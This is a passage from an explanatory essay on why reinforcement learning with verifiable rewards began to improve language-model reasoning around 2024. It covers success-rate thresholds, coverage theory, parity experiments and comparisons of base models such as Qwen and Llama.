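DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning with R1-Zero because, the team argued, solutions written by people often leave out the reflection and checking that led to them, so a model that learns to imitate them may be slower to discover those habits. This may partly explain why Shao and colleagues, who began from a fine-tuned model, gained so little. But R1 did go through supervised fine-tuning, on examples that included long reasoning, and scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, slightly above R1-Zero. The content of the examples seems to matter more than whether a model goes through supervised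 fine-tuning at all.

### Prior knowledge and room to think

Shunyu Yao, an OpenAI researcher, makes the broadest case for pretraining in *The Second Half* (2025). He divides reinforcement learning into the algorithm, the environment a program acts in, and the prior knowledge it starts with. Researchers had long concentrated on algorithms. OpenAI planned early on to work on environments too, turning games, websites and eventually whole computers into places to train programs. This produced programs that could play the video game Dota or control a robotic hand. But skill in one domain did not carry over to another, and OpenAI never came close to a program that could use a computer. Yao thinks these programs lacked prior knowledge, which language pretraining later supplied.

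Some knowledge of language was not enough. In 2019, Yao trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to play text-based adventure games. It needed millions of steps of reinforcement learning to improve at a single game, and what it learned did not help with new ones. He noticed that people handle a new game better because they can think before they act. They can work out, for example, that a dungeon is dangerous and that they should look for a weapon first.

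In classical reinforcement learning theory, letting a program think should make learning harder. Yao asks the reader to imagine two boxes, one of which contains $1 million. A random pick is worth $500,000 on average. With 998 more empty boxes it is worth $1,000, and with infinitely many it is worth nothing. Thoughts are like the empty boxes, since there is no limit to how many are possible and none earns a reward directly. Yao argues that a pretrained model doesn't pick at random, because its training text contained many similar thoughts that help it choose better. He concedes that he can't fully explain why this works. He writes that once a model has the knowledge and the freedom to reason, the reinforcement learning algorithm "might be the most trivial part".

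Yao's argument helps explain why reinforcement learning works better on language models than on networks that start with no knowledge, but it is less helpful for explaining why this happened only in 2024. OpenAI had GPT-3 in 2020, and researchers were prompting models to write out their reasoning by 2022, so both of his ingredients existed at least two years before o1. To explain the date, he would have to add that prior knowledge had to reach a certain level, and he doesn't say what that level was or how to measure it. Yao acknowledges the role of hindsight, ending his account of the recipe with Steve Jobs's remark that people can connect the dots only when looking backwards.

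The DeepSeek-AI Team offers some evidence that longer reasoning helps. On the problems from 2024 competitions, it had GPT-4o write 16 separate answers to each question and took the most common one. Together, these answers used more tokens than one of R1's, yet GPT-4o's accuracy hardly improved. The team thinks this is because separate attempts can't build on one another, whereas R1 can detect an error and draw on the failed attempt to try something else. This favours a version of the length explanation in which extra tokens help only a model that can use them effectively. But R1 and GPT-4o also differ in base model and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

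### Engineering and the learning algorithm

Lambert, who helped build the reasoning model Olmo 3, gives three reasons why reinforcement learning works now: training has become more stable, base models have become good enough, and mathematics and code provide clear rewards. He lists stability first but still considers it a research problem. One remaining difficulty is entropy collapse, in which a model's answers become so similar that it stops exploring new approaches.

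Lambert refers to "multiple sources" for his view that base models first had to reach a certain level. He is reporting other people's findings, possibly including DeepSeek's, so his agreement with DeepSeek should not count as independent confirmation.

DeepSeek's training software illustrates the engineering involved. It has separate modules for generating answers, scoring them and updating the model. Most of them move their models out of GPU memory when they finish, to make room for the next stage. The system checks answers against the rules while other computation continues, so that running code delays training less. It also predicts several tokens at once, which shortens the wait for the longest answers. These improvements make a run of thousands of steps practical without changing how the model learns from its rewards. They could have taken years to accumulate, and companies have little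 reason to announce each one.

In his textbook, Lambert describes the change as mainly moving effort between existing stages of training. He also thinks progress depends on a wide variety of verifiable problems, including ones whose solutions nobody knows in advance but a program can check. Much of this fits the compute and task explanations, but it gives little support to the idea that a new algorithm caused the jump.

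The other developers don't give much credit to the algorithm either. DeepSeek's researchers invented GRPO and had an obvious reason to present it as the breakthrough, but they reported that PPO performed nearly as well after careful tuning. That deserves more weight than praise for their own method would. Yao's remark also suggests that the algorithm mattered little, but he was writing about the approach in general and gave no details of o1's training. OpenAI has a commercial incentive to keep those details from its competitors, including any change to the algorithm that did matter.

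## The mathematics of learning from rare successes

Base models improved gradually, but the gains from reinforcement learning jumped. Elementary probability gives one possible explanation for how gradual improvement could have caused the jump. A model learns by comparing its correct answers with its wrong ones, so if correct answers are very rare, it almost never has one to compare. A modest improvement in the base model can then produce enough correct answers for training to start working.

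### When a group of answers teaches nothing

As in the example with the primes, a group of answers teaches the model nothing if all of them are wrong, and the same is true if all are right. For a group of G independent answers, the probability that all fail is (1 − p)^G and the probability that all succeed is p^G. The share of groups that carry any signal is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

The table applies the formula to training steps like R1-Zero's, with 16 answers to each of 32 questions, assuming for simplicity that every question has the same success rate.

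| Success rate (p) | Groups of 16 with a signal | Useful groups among 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.16% | 0.05 |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 15% | 4.8 |
| 0.1 | 81% | 26 |
| 0.5 | over 99.9% | 32 |
| 0.99 | 15% | 4.8 |

A model with a success rate of one in 10,000 would get a useful group about once every 20 steps, compared with 26 per step at a success rate of one in ten. The signal also weakens when problems become too easy, so a model that keeps improving needs harder ones.

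Two models with the same average score can get different amounts of training signal. Suppose one model solves each problem 10% of the time, while another always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest. Both score 10%, but the first gets a signal from 81% of its groups and the second gets none.

### How long a model stays stuck

A toy example shows how the success rate affects the speed of learning. Suppose a model is trained on a single problem and has one adjustable number, θ, which sets its success rate through p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). The rate is one half at θ = 0 and about one in 10,000 at θ = −9.2. Suppose also that training follows the exact gradient of the expected reward, without the randomness of sampling.

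A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the expected reward is p. Its gradient with respect to θ is p(1 − p), and θ grows at that rate. A small change in θ changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so p grows at the rate p²(1 − p)². When p is small, this is close to p², so halving the success rate cuts the growth rate of p to about a quarter. The time needed to leave a low starting rate, p₀, is about 1/p₀.

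GRPO divides each answer's difference from the average reward by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is √(p(1 − p)) when answers are scored only as right or wrong. This makes the updates larger when successes are rare. In the toy model, θ then grows at the rate √(p(1 − p)), and the time to leave a low starting success rate falls to about 2/√p₀. The table gives the time to reach a success rate of one half, in arbitrary units.

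| Starting rate (p₀) | Plain gradient | Divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 10,017 | 200 |
| 0.001 | 1,013 | 63 |
| 0.01 | 108 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 13 | 5 |

With the plain gradient, a model that starts at 0.01% accuracy takes about 9,000 units to reach 0.1%, another 900 to reach 1%, and only 108 more to reach 50%. Its accuracy would therefore stay below 1% for about 99% of the run, then rise suddenly.

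The same arithmetic makes the result of a fixed training budget very sensitive to the starting point. After 500 units, a model that began at 0.1% has reached only 0.2%, whereas one that began at 0.4% is above 99%. A developer who tried both would probably conclude that the method works only on the second model, although both began almost equally bad at the problem.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, generalized this comparison. They showed that several popular algorithms each perform gradient ascent on an increasing function of p. For plain REINFORCE, the function is p itself. For GRPO, it is approximately the arcsine of √p, which is much steeper near zero.

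The 2/√p₀ approximation, however, holds only when the starting rate is well above 1/G, where G is the number of answers per group. Their formulas imply that dividing by the standard deviation can enlarge the average update by at most √(G − 1), which is about 3.9 for 16 answers. With groups of that size, a model starting at 0.0001 would need roughly 2,600 units to escape, instead of the 200 in the table.

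Davis and Recht also analysed rejection sampling, in which the model keeps answering until it has a set number of correct answers and then trains on those. This amounts to gradient ascent on the logarithm of p. In the toy model, it shortens the escape from a starting p of 0.0001, which then takes about 10 units of time, but the first updates each need around 10,000 attempts per correct answer. The total number of answers still grows as 1/p₀, so the method reduces the number of updates much more than the number of answers the model must generate.

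Davis and Recht concluded that these algorithms, however sophisticated, cannot make progress unless the base model or the engineer can produce correct answers. They also saw no general reason to prefer one function of p over another. That counts against the strong form of the algorithm explanation, though the toy model suggests that the choice of function can matter a lot for a model close to the threshold.

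The toy model illustrates a mechanism but can't predict how long a real run will take. A real model has billions of adjustable numbers and learns from many problems at once, so success on one problem can raise its chances on another. Real gradients are also noisy. A model that rarely succeeds goes for long stretches without an update, then occasionally gets a large one, which may or may not move it in a useful direction.

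### Small errors in long solutions

Success rates on hard problems can also change much faster than the underlying skill. Suppose a solution takes 50 steps, the model gets each step right with the same probability, and any mistake ruins the answer. The chance of a correct answer is then that probability raised to the 50th power.

| Reliability per step | Correct answers | Average attempts per correct answer | Groups of 16 with a signal |
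|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.0014% | 70,000 | 0.02% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 194 | 8% |
| 97% | 22% | 5 | 98% |

If a problem takes 50 independent steps and every one must be right, raising a model's reliability per step from 80% to 90% makes correct answers about 360 times as common, from roughly 1 in 70,000 attempts to 1 in 200. Reinforcement learning on whole problems would therefore go from almost no signal to plenty, even though tests of single steps would show only steady progress.

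This is also an illustration, and the assumption that steps are independent is doubtful. Mistakes tend to cluster on hard steps, and there may be several ways to reach the right answer. A model may also catch its own errors. If it gets 80% of steps right at first and repairs half of its mistakes, it ends up with 90% right. On these assumptions, giving a model room to check its answer can help as much as starting from a considerably better base model, so the length and base-model explanations could both be about reaching the same threshold.

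### What the base model must already cover

Theorists have studied the same problem without assuming a one-number model or independent steps. They use coverage, which describes how likely the base model is to write the answers an ideal trained model would write.

*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) defines a coverage coefficient as the largest ratio, across all answers, of the ideal model's probability to the base model's. If the ideal model always gives a particular answer and the base model gives it one time in 10,000, the coefficient is at least 10,000. A high coefficient means poor coverage, because it is roughly the number of answers one must draw from the base model before a good one turns up by chance.

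The main theorem gives a minimum number of answers that any algorithm in the framework must generate. Unless the algorithm checks a sizeable fraction of all possible answers, this number must grow with the coverage coefficient, up to a ceiling set by the problem's other parameters. The proof uses a case in which a single good answer is hidden among many. An algorithm can either search blindly through possible settings of the model, which takes exponentially long as the number of settings grows, or keep sampling from the base model until the good answer appears.

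Poor coverage does not necessarily increase the number of answers that someone has to check. Foster and colleagues point to an earlier algorithm that seeks out informative answers and needs relatively few rewards even when the base model is poor, but nobody knows how to run it efficiently. This matters for the timing because most of the computation went into generating answers, not checking them, and the theorem implies that this computation is hard to avoid with a weak base model.

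The theorem applies to a simplified language model, comparable to one in which training changes only the last layer. Foster and colleagues cite some evidence that post-training of real models behaves similarly. But the theorem does not cover the long training runs that produced o1 and R1, which may have changed those models more deeply.

They also found that the requirement is weaker for an algorithm that can return to a partial answer and explore one step at a time. Under an additional assumption about the ideal model, such an algorithm needs good coverage only of individual steps. In the 50-step example with 80% reliability, a correct solution takes 70,000 attempts on average, but a correct next step takes only 1.25. With a reliable way to check each step, the model could build a whole solution in about 63 single-step attempts. This is why process rewards are attractive, though DeepSeek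 tried and dropped them.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study how pretraining produces coverage. They measure it by the share of good answers that the model is at least N times less likely to write than the source of its training text is. They prove that a low share is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to work, where a model writes N answers and a verifier picks the best. For reinforcement learning with GRPO, they say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary.

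Long correct answers need not be as rare as the compounding example suggests, provided the training text contains enough good ones. A common measure of how far a model departs from its training text adds up the discrepancies over all the tokens, so it grows with the length of the answer. A simple bound based on that measure implies that the number of samples needed rises exponentially with length, much as in the 50-step table. But when Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task, coverage ended up about the same even though the total discrepancy grew in proportion to length.

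They explain this by showing that predicting the next token improves coverage as a side effect, and does so faster than it reduces the total discrepancy. In the graph task, further pretraining kept reducing the discrepancy but sometimes made coverage worse. Pretraining loss, the usual measure of progress, therefore may not show when a base model becomes ready for reinforcement learning.

### A rare method that training can amplify

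Sometimes correct answers are common but good reasoning is rare. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2026) studies this case with a task called parity, in which the model receives a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1, and has to give their product. It is extremely hard for neural networks to learn to do this in one step, because changing any single number flips the sign of the answer. The task becomes easy if the model writes down the running product after each number.

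Tsilivis and colleagues pretrained models on a mixture in which a fraction s of the examples showed the running products and the rest gave only the final answer. The models learned to reproduce the mixture. They wrote a long, correct solution with probability s. Otherwise they guessed the answer and were right half the time.

Now suppose that reinforcement learning trains the model only on its correct answers. All the long solutions are kept, but only half of the guesses are. In each round, the share of long solutions rises from s to 2s/(1 + s), which doubles their odds. Starting at 5%, the share rises to about 10%, 17%, 30% and 46% over four rounds. Even a starting share of one in a million would pass one third after 19 rounds.

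If the model always picks the most likely next token, it stops after one token when s is below one third and writes out all the running products when s is above it, so accuracy jumps from 50% to 100% at that point. If the model instead samples tokens according to their probabilities, accuracy is (1 + s)/2, which rises smoothly and is 67% when s is one third. So some of the apparent suddenness can come from how researchers measure accuracy.

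Tsilivis and colleagues proved that, for a simplified linear model and a reward that checks the whole chain of steps, pretraining followed by reinforcement learning solves parity efficiently as long as the long solutions are not exponentially rare. This means s may shrink as d grows, but no faster than 1/dᵏ for some fixed k. The number of reinforcement learning rounds grows only with the logarithm of (1 − s)/s, but each round is a full training phase, and the proof allows for more training per round as s falls.

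Much the same happened in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. When the task involved 50 numbers and 25% of the examples had long solutions, the model's preferred answers were still no better than guesses after pretraining on more than 12 million examples. GRPO then raised accuracy to 100% within a small number of updates, and the answers grew from 1 token to 50. When reinforcement learning began too early in pretraining, however, the answers could become longer without becoming reliable.

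In a less artificial test, Tsilivis and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, on GSM8K after removing the worked solutions from about 95% of the examples. Reinforcement learning then lengthened the model's answers and quickly made it as accurate as a model fine-tuned with every solution intact.

These results support a version of the base-model explanation in which pretraining text needs to contain only a small amount of careful worked reasoning. They also suggest why R1-Zero's answers grew longer. Training favours long answers if they are correct more often, even if the reward doesn't depend on length. A small generation budget would interfere with this by cutting off long solutions before they could earn a reward.

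### How much a rollout can teach

A verdict of right or wrong carries, on average, at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss. If a rollout succeeds with probability p, its verdict carries an average of −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. This is 1 bit at p = 0.5, 0.47 at 0.1, 0.08 at 0.01 and only 0.0015 at 0.0001, because the verdict is then almost always "wrong", as expected.

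In pretraining, the model can learn from every token. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, a token can provide up to 16 bits of information early in pretraining and probably about 3 for most of the run. At 3 bits per token, a 10,000-token text would provide 30,000 bits, compared with at most one bit from an RL rollout of the same length.

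The philosopher Toby Ord and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel have both used comparisons of this kind to argue that reinforcement learning is inefficient. Patel's version also implies a threshold, because pretraining first has to raise the success rate to a useful level. Suppose each tenfold rise in the success rate takes about the same amount of pretraining. Raising it from one in 100,000 to one in ten then takes four equal stages of pretraining, and a rollout yields more than a tenth of a bit of information only in the last. The base model would therefore become a good candidate for reinforcement learning only quite late in its development.

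*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, argues that the few bits from reinforcement learning all concern the task, while most of those from pretraining do not. Predicting a particular word in the middle of a solution may have little to do with getting the answer right. The essay also claims that reinforcement learning can produce strong gains in as few as ten steps, and that fine-tuning a model on its own successful answers works less well, even though this gives it something to learn from every token. It includes no measurements for either claim, but both are reasons to doubt that the number of bits alone determines how fast a model learns.

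The essay agrees with Patel about the threshold, though. Reinforcement learning can refine abilities a model nearly has, but it doesn't provide enough information to teach a language from scratch. On this view, mid-training makes correct answers common enough to reward and leaves less for reinforcement learning to change.

### How firm is the threshold?

Developers can make a threshold easier to cross, most obviously by using easier problems. At 80% reliability per step, a 50-step problem gives a signal in only 0.02% of groups of 16 attempts, but a 10-step problem gives one in 84%. If practice on short problems raises reliability to 90%, about 8% of groups on the 50-step problem give a signal, and training can continue there. Developers already had such problems in GSM8K and MATH.

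A larger group is more likely to be useful, but it also takes more answers. At p = 0.001, increasing the group from 16 answers to 64 raises the share of useful groups from 1.6% to 6.2%, but the model still writes about 1,000 answers for each useful group.

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, tested group size with a 1-billion-parameter model. They had it answer each question 64 times, then sorted the questions into a hard set, with at most 8 correct answers each, and an easy set, with at least 16. They trained on each set with either 5 or 64 answers per question. Both group sizes reached similar peak accuracy. Groups of 64 needed fewer questions to reach it, but groups of 5 used much less computing power, especially on the hard set. So a shortage of answers per question is unlikely to have limited the earlier work, particularly since Shao and colleagues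 already used 64.

Worked examples in the prompt can also help. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) at first added two solved problems to half of the training prompts, then gradually reduced that share to zero. The method was tried with two 3-billion-parameter models on five kinds of puzzle, most of which the models initially solved less than 5% of the time. The final models, tested without examples, did better than models trained with ordinary GRPO in all ten cases, by 1 to 22 percentage points. With a different learning algorithm, however, the examples helped on three puzzles and hurt on two.

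Agashe and colleagues needed only 20 solved problems for each kind of puzzle. A more advanced model, GPT-5.2, wrote out the reasoning, but people could have written 20 examples by hand in 2022. A low starting success rate could therefore have been overcome, at least on narrow tasks.

Their experiments also show that the same starting success rate can lead to very different results. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct began at 1.3% both on sorting words and on carrying out a series of operations on a grid of numbers. Ordinary GRPO raised it to 53% on the first task but only 6% on the second. Perhaps the few grid puzzles it could solve were the shortest ones and it learned little from them about the rest, or perhaps the longer ones required a skill it lacked. The toy model doesn't account for either possibility.

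Partial credit can also provide a signal when complete successes are rare. Agashe and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write Q, an unusual programming language used in finance, and rewarded it for each test its program passed. The model initially solved none of the problems. After ordinary GRPO, 89% of its programs were valid Q code and they passed 27% of the tests, but only 5% passed every test. Adding worked examples during training raised the share that passed every test to 26%.

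So partial credit got the model to start learning, but mostly the easier things that earned credit. Bansal and colleagues saw a starker case when they trained very early versions of their model, which solved about 2% of GSM8K problems. Some runs improved substantially while others, identical except for their random seed, did not, which suggests that luck can decide whether training works when successes are this rare. In one of the failed runs, the model earned little more than the small reward for putting its answer in the right format.

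The threshold therefore depends on the problems, the reward and the training budget as well as on the base model. The same model can be above it on one task and far below it on another. This fits DeepSeek's results on the AIME, where its attempts with small models failed and a later one with a stronger model succeeded.

But rare successes can't explain the modest gains on easier mathematics. Shao and colleagues' model solved nearly half of the MATH problems before reinforcement learning, so it should have had plenty of correct and incorrect answers to compare. Their reward model also gave graded scores, which can differ even when every answer is wrong. Minerva solved about a third of the MATH problems in 2022. At that rate, most groups of 16 answers to the same problem would include both correct and incorrect ones, unless its successes were concentrated on a few problems. If the base-model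 explanation is right about MATH, better models must have contributed something besides more frequent correct answers, such as a better ability to use long chains of thought.

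## The same training applied to different starting models

Researchers can give different base models the same reinforcement learning and see which ones improve. This is one way to find out what newer base models contributed besides more frequent correct answers.

### Two models learn a number game

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compared Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B with Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. Both models have about 3 billion parameters and came out in September 2024, so neither size nor release date can explain a difference between them.

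The models learned to play Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers by ordinary arithmetic to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 makes 32. The game takes almost no mathematical knowledge, but it requires trying combinations and discarding those that fail. Each model trained with PPO for 250 steps, writing four answers of up to 1,024 tokens for each problem. Both began with similar, low scores. Around step 30, Qwen started writing much longer answers and its accuracy climbed. Qwen finished at about 60% accuracy and Llama at about 30%.

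Gandhi and colleagues suspected that Qwen had useful habits from the start, and looked for four: checking a result (verification), abandoning an approach that isn't working (backtracking), setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to count these in the models' answers. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama. A larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, generally showed them more often than the smaller one, but still rarely backtracked.

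To test whether the habits mattered, the group fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 Countdown solutions before reinforcement learning. They instructed Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the solutions using particular habits. When the examples included backtracking, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen after reinforcement learning. Llama did just as well when every example ended in a wrong answer, so it can't have been copying correct solutions.

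One further version left the reasoning empty, and another filled it with as many meaningless placeholder tokens as the real examples had. Llama finished at only 30–35% with these versions. This is evidence against the simplest form of the length explanation, that extra tokens help regardless of what they contain.

The same approach worked with more general text. Gandhi and colleagues had a larger Qwen model rewrite mathematical web pages as questions with worked reasoning, and made two sets of 8.3 million tokens, one rich in the four habits and one with few of them. Llama again matched Qwen at Countdown after further pretraining on the first set, but improved little after pretraining on the second.

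People could have written the 1,000 Countdown examples by hand in 2022, just as they could have written the solved puzzles that Agashe and colleagues put in their prompts. But Countdown is a narrow test, and search habits may matter less on problems that also require mathematical knowledge.

### Ten base models, one recipe

In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied GRPO to ten base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 8,000 problems from GSM8K and MATH, using a fixed rule to reward correct final answers. They kept the training settings the same throughout but gave some weaker models simpler prompts. They also found that the difficulty of the problems had to suit the model.

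All ten models improved. The oldest, Mistral 7B from 2023, rose from 21.2% to 75.0% on GSM8K. This seems to weaken the base-model explanation, because anyone could have downloaded that model a year before o1.

On harder problems, Mistral 7B's results looked much less like o1's. Its score on MATH-500 rose only from 4.2% to 15.8%, and it still solved almost nothing on the AIME. Many of its answers reached the length limit. When Zeng and colleagues read its answers, they found incoherent text in a mixture of languages, and checking and backtracking had not become more common. Training it on the harder MATH problems made things worse, since its answers grew longer without becoming more accurate.

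Even the improvement on MATH-500 may owe little to better reasoning. Base models often fail to answer in the expected form, and their scores depend heavily on the prompt. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 69.0% on MATH-500 when given only the question, 50.6% with the prompt format of Qwen's chat models, and 0.0% with the prompt DeepSeek had used for R1-Zero. Reinforcement learning can therefore add dozens of points just by teaching a model to respond properly to a prompt.

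Other groups' measurements give a fairer starting point for four of the ten models. Shao and colleagues tested Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath-Base on MATH with worked examples in the prompt. *OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B the same way on MATH-500. The figure for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is the score with only the question in the prompt.

| Base model | Released | Before, by Zeng and colleagues' measurement | Before, with another group's prompt | After reinforcement learning |
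|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2023 | 4.2% | 14.3% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeekMath-Base 7B | February 2024 | 19.4% | 36.2% | 39.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 13.6% | 20.8% | 23.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | September 2024 | 63.6% | 69.0% | 80.2% |

Measured from their scores with the better prompts, the first three models gained between 1.5 and 3.4 points and made 2–5% fewer errors. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 11 points and made 36% fewer errors. The small gains could be noise, because the scores come from different groups and two of them are from the full MATH test instead of the 500-problem selection. The contrast with Qwen is too large to be noise, but it may be partly due to the training problems, if the weaker models practised on easier ones.

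DeepSeekMath-Base is the most informative of the four because Shao and colleagues had started from the same model in early 2024. The 2025 recipe used a fixed rule instead of a reward model and skipped supervised fine-tuning, and the model's answers grew from about 300 tokens to over 1,200. Yet it scored only 39.6%, well below the 51.7% that Shao and colleagues had reached. A cleaner reward and longer answers were evidently not enough to turn that base model into something like R1. But Zeng and colleagues describe the progress after only 80 iterations, whereas R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, so this comparison does not rule out the compute explanation.

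A model can acquire the habits of checking and backtracking during reinforcement learning even if it rarely shows them beforehand. Mistral-Small-24B, a larger model from January 2025, showed almost none of either at the start. After training, about half of its answers to a set of olympiad problems contained such behaviour, according to GPT-4o. Its MATH-500 score rose from 43.6% to 70.6%, and its average AIME score from 0.5% to 13.1%. Checking and systematic listing of cases also became three to four times as common in DeepSeekMath-Base and Llama-3.1-8B, but their MATH-500 scores barely rose above what a better prompt could produce. A model apparently also needs enough mathematical knowledge to benefit from a second attempt at a competition problem.

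Zeng and colleagues then varied the starting point of a single model by fine-tuning Mistral-Small-24B on short worked solutions for 100 or 500 steps before reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned versions began with higher accuracy than the base model but levelled off lower, and 500 steps did more harm than 100. This fits the suspicion that supervised fine-tuning limited the later gains in *DeepSeekMath*, though it is unlikely to have been the main limit, given how DeepSeekMath-Base performed without it.

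### Changing what Llama had read

Comparing Qwen with Llama can't show which difference between them matters, because neither Alibaba nor Meta has published its model's training text. A better experiment is to take one Llama model, change its training text, and repeat the reinforcement learning.

Wang and colleagues first confirmed the gap in mathematics. After the same training with GRPO, Qwen2.5-3B improved on both easy and hard tests. Llama-3.2-3B barely improved, and on GSM8K it got worse. It tended to give a final answer immediately and then repeat itself until it reached the limit of 4,096 tokens.

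Wang and colleagues then mid-trained Llama on 20 billion tokens of mathematical web text and repeated the reinforcement learning. Mid-training on the MegaMath-Web-Pro collection led to much better results, while FineMath-4plus helped only slightly and did not stop the repetition. Adding long worked solutions, with reflection and backtracking, raised scores further but made training unstable. The researchers stabilized it by changing the prompt and raising the limit on response length in stages, from 2,048 tokens to 8,192.

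More mid-training also helped. Versions of Llama with 70 billion and 100 billion tokens of mid-training scored about the same on ordinary tests before reinforcement learning, but the 100-billion-token version did better afterwards.

For the final models, Wang and colleagues trained the model on 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, then split it into three versions and trained each on another 20 billion. One version received long solutions, one received short solutions, and one received both. After reinforcement learning, the long-solution version performed about as well as Qwen2.5-3B. Accuracy before reinforcement learning was a poor guide to how much a model would gain. The long-solution version had scored 25.8% on MATH-500, below the short-solution version's 31.4%, but later overtook it.

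By a standard estimate (six operations per parameter per token), all this mid-training took about 4 × 10²¹ operations. That is just over 1% of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, so computing power would not have been an obstacle in 2022. But a Llama model from 2024 had graded and rewritten many of the web pages, and the long solutions came from R1, which did not exist before 2025. The version trained on short solutions used no text from R1 and did only slightly worse, which suggests that more and better mathematical text accounts for most of the improvement.

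In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) separated the base model's quality from its success rate. They had each model answer every problem 16 times and kept only the problems it got right between 1 and 15 times. Every model therefore had both successes and failures to learn from, so a lack of either can't explain any remaining difference between models.

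In one experiment, Rahman and colleagues trained models on eight mathematics problems. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the version Meta had already trained to follow instructions, came within 1% of its highest training reward after 55 steps. Qwen2.5-1.5B took 170 steps and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302. By those points, Llama had gained 10.8 percentage points on MATH-500, compared with 32.1 and 29.7 for the two Qwen models. The researchers concluded that Llama had memorised the eight problems while the Qwen models had learned something more general. Llama did generalise when trained on 512 or more problems.

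The difference in gains is probably exaggerated, because the Qwen models were base models and had more to gain from learning the answer format. Liu and colleagues measured 33.0% on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with the Qwen chat prompt and 61.8% with no prompt format. That 29-point difference is almost equal to the gain from training. The difference in how quickly the models exhausted the training problems is harder to explain this way.

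Llama's answers were more varied than Qwen's, so its problem was not that it tried too few approaches. The difference was that Llama's written steps often did not support its final answer, even when the answer was correct. Rahman and colleagues call reasoning faithful when the steps justify the answer, and they used a language model to judge whether they did.

The variety of a model's faithful answers matched the results in mathematics, science and graph puzzles. Faithfulness alone did not match them in science, where nearly all the models' correct answers were faithful but some models still generalised better than others. Because there were so few models, this is only a promising pattern, but it fits the idea that a model needs several sound ways of attacking a problem so that the reward can favour the better ones.

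Qwen's advantage also depended on the subject. On graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining text, Qwen needed a larger set of training problems too. This suggests that familiarity with mathematics matters more than anything specific to Qwen's design.

Rahman and colleagues then repaired Llama in two stages, first training the base model on another 52 billion tokens of mathematics and then fine-tuning it on answers to 43,500 problems. Some versions skipped the first stage, and some were fine-tuned on full reasoning while others were given only finished solutions to the same problems. After reinforcement learning on eight problems, only the versions fine-tuned on full reasoning had improved substantially, and the one also trained on the extra mathematics had improved most. The pattern was the same when the model's own majority answer replaced the verifier. With deliberately corrupted answers,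 full reasoning helped only when the model had also been trained on the extra mathematics.

The full-reasoning examples came from a 2025 collection of long solutions by R1. This repair and the long-solution version of OctoThinker both show what a 3-billion-parameter model lacked, but they used material that nobody had in 2022.

### Can a model tell when it is wrong?

A long chain of thought is most useful if the model can recognise its own mistakes. If it can't, rechecking may lead it to abandon a correct answer as readily as a wrong one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured this ability with what they called the generation-verification gap. A model writes many answers, scores them itself, and keeps or gives more weight to those it scores highly. If J(f) is the average accuracy of all the answers from model f, and J(f′) is the average after this selection, then:

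gap = J(f′) − J(f)

Suppose a model writes 100 answers to a problem, 40 of them correct, and then accepts 50, including 26 of the correct ones. Accuracy among the accepted answers is 52%, so the gap is 12 percentage points. Song and colleagues also used a relative gap, which divides the improvement by the largest possible improvement. Here that is 12 out of 60 points, or 20%. They calculated the relative gap for each problem and took the average.

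In RLVR a program assigns the rewards, but the model has to check its own steps as it writes. The gap may therefore determine how much a model gains from a larger generation budget. If so, better base models and longer answers would be two parts of the same explanation.

Song and colleagues had each model write 128 answers per problem on GSM8K and MATH. The smallest models, including two with half a billion parameters and Meta's Llama 2 7B from 2023, almost never had a positive gap, although they solved some problems. The same was true of models in the older Pythia and OPT families. Medium and large models could usefully judge their own answers, at least when they wrote out some reasoning before giving a score.

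With that method of scoring, the relative gap grew steadily with the computing power used in pretraining, but the absolute gap showed no such trend. A likely reason is that stronger models are better at judging answers but also make fewer and subtler mistakes. When Song and colleagues had one model judge another's work, the gap grew with the judge's ability and shrank with the writer's. Larger models gradually became better judges of their own work, relative to the errors they still made, and these results give no evidence of a sudden change in 2024.

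A model's own judgement was also a poor substitute for an outside verifier. When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on answers the models themselves had approved, the gap fell to zero within a few rounds, regardless of model size.

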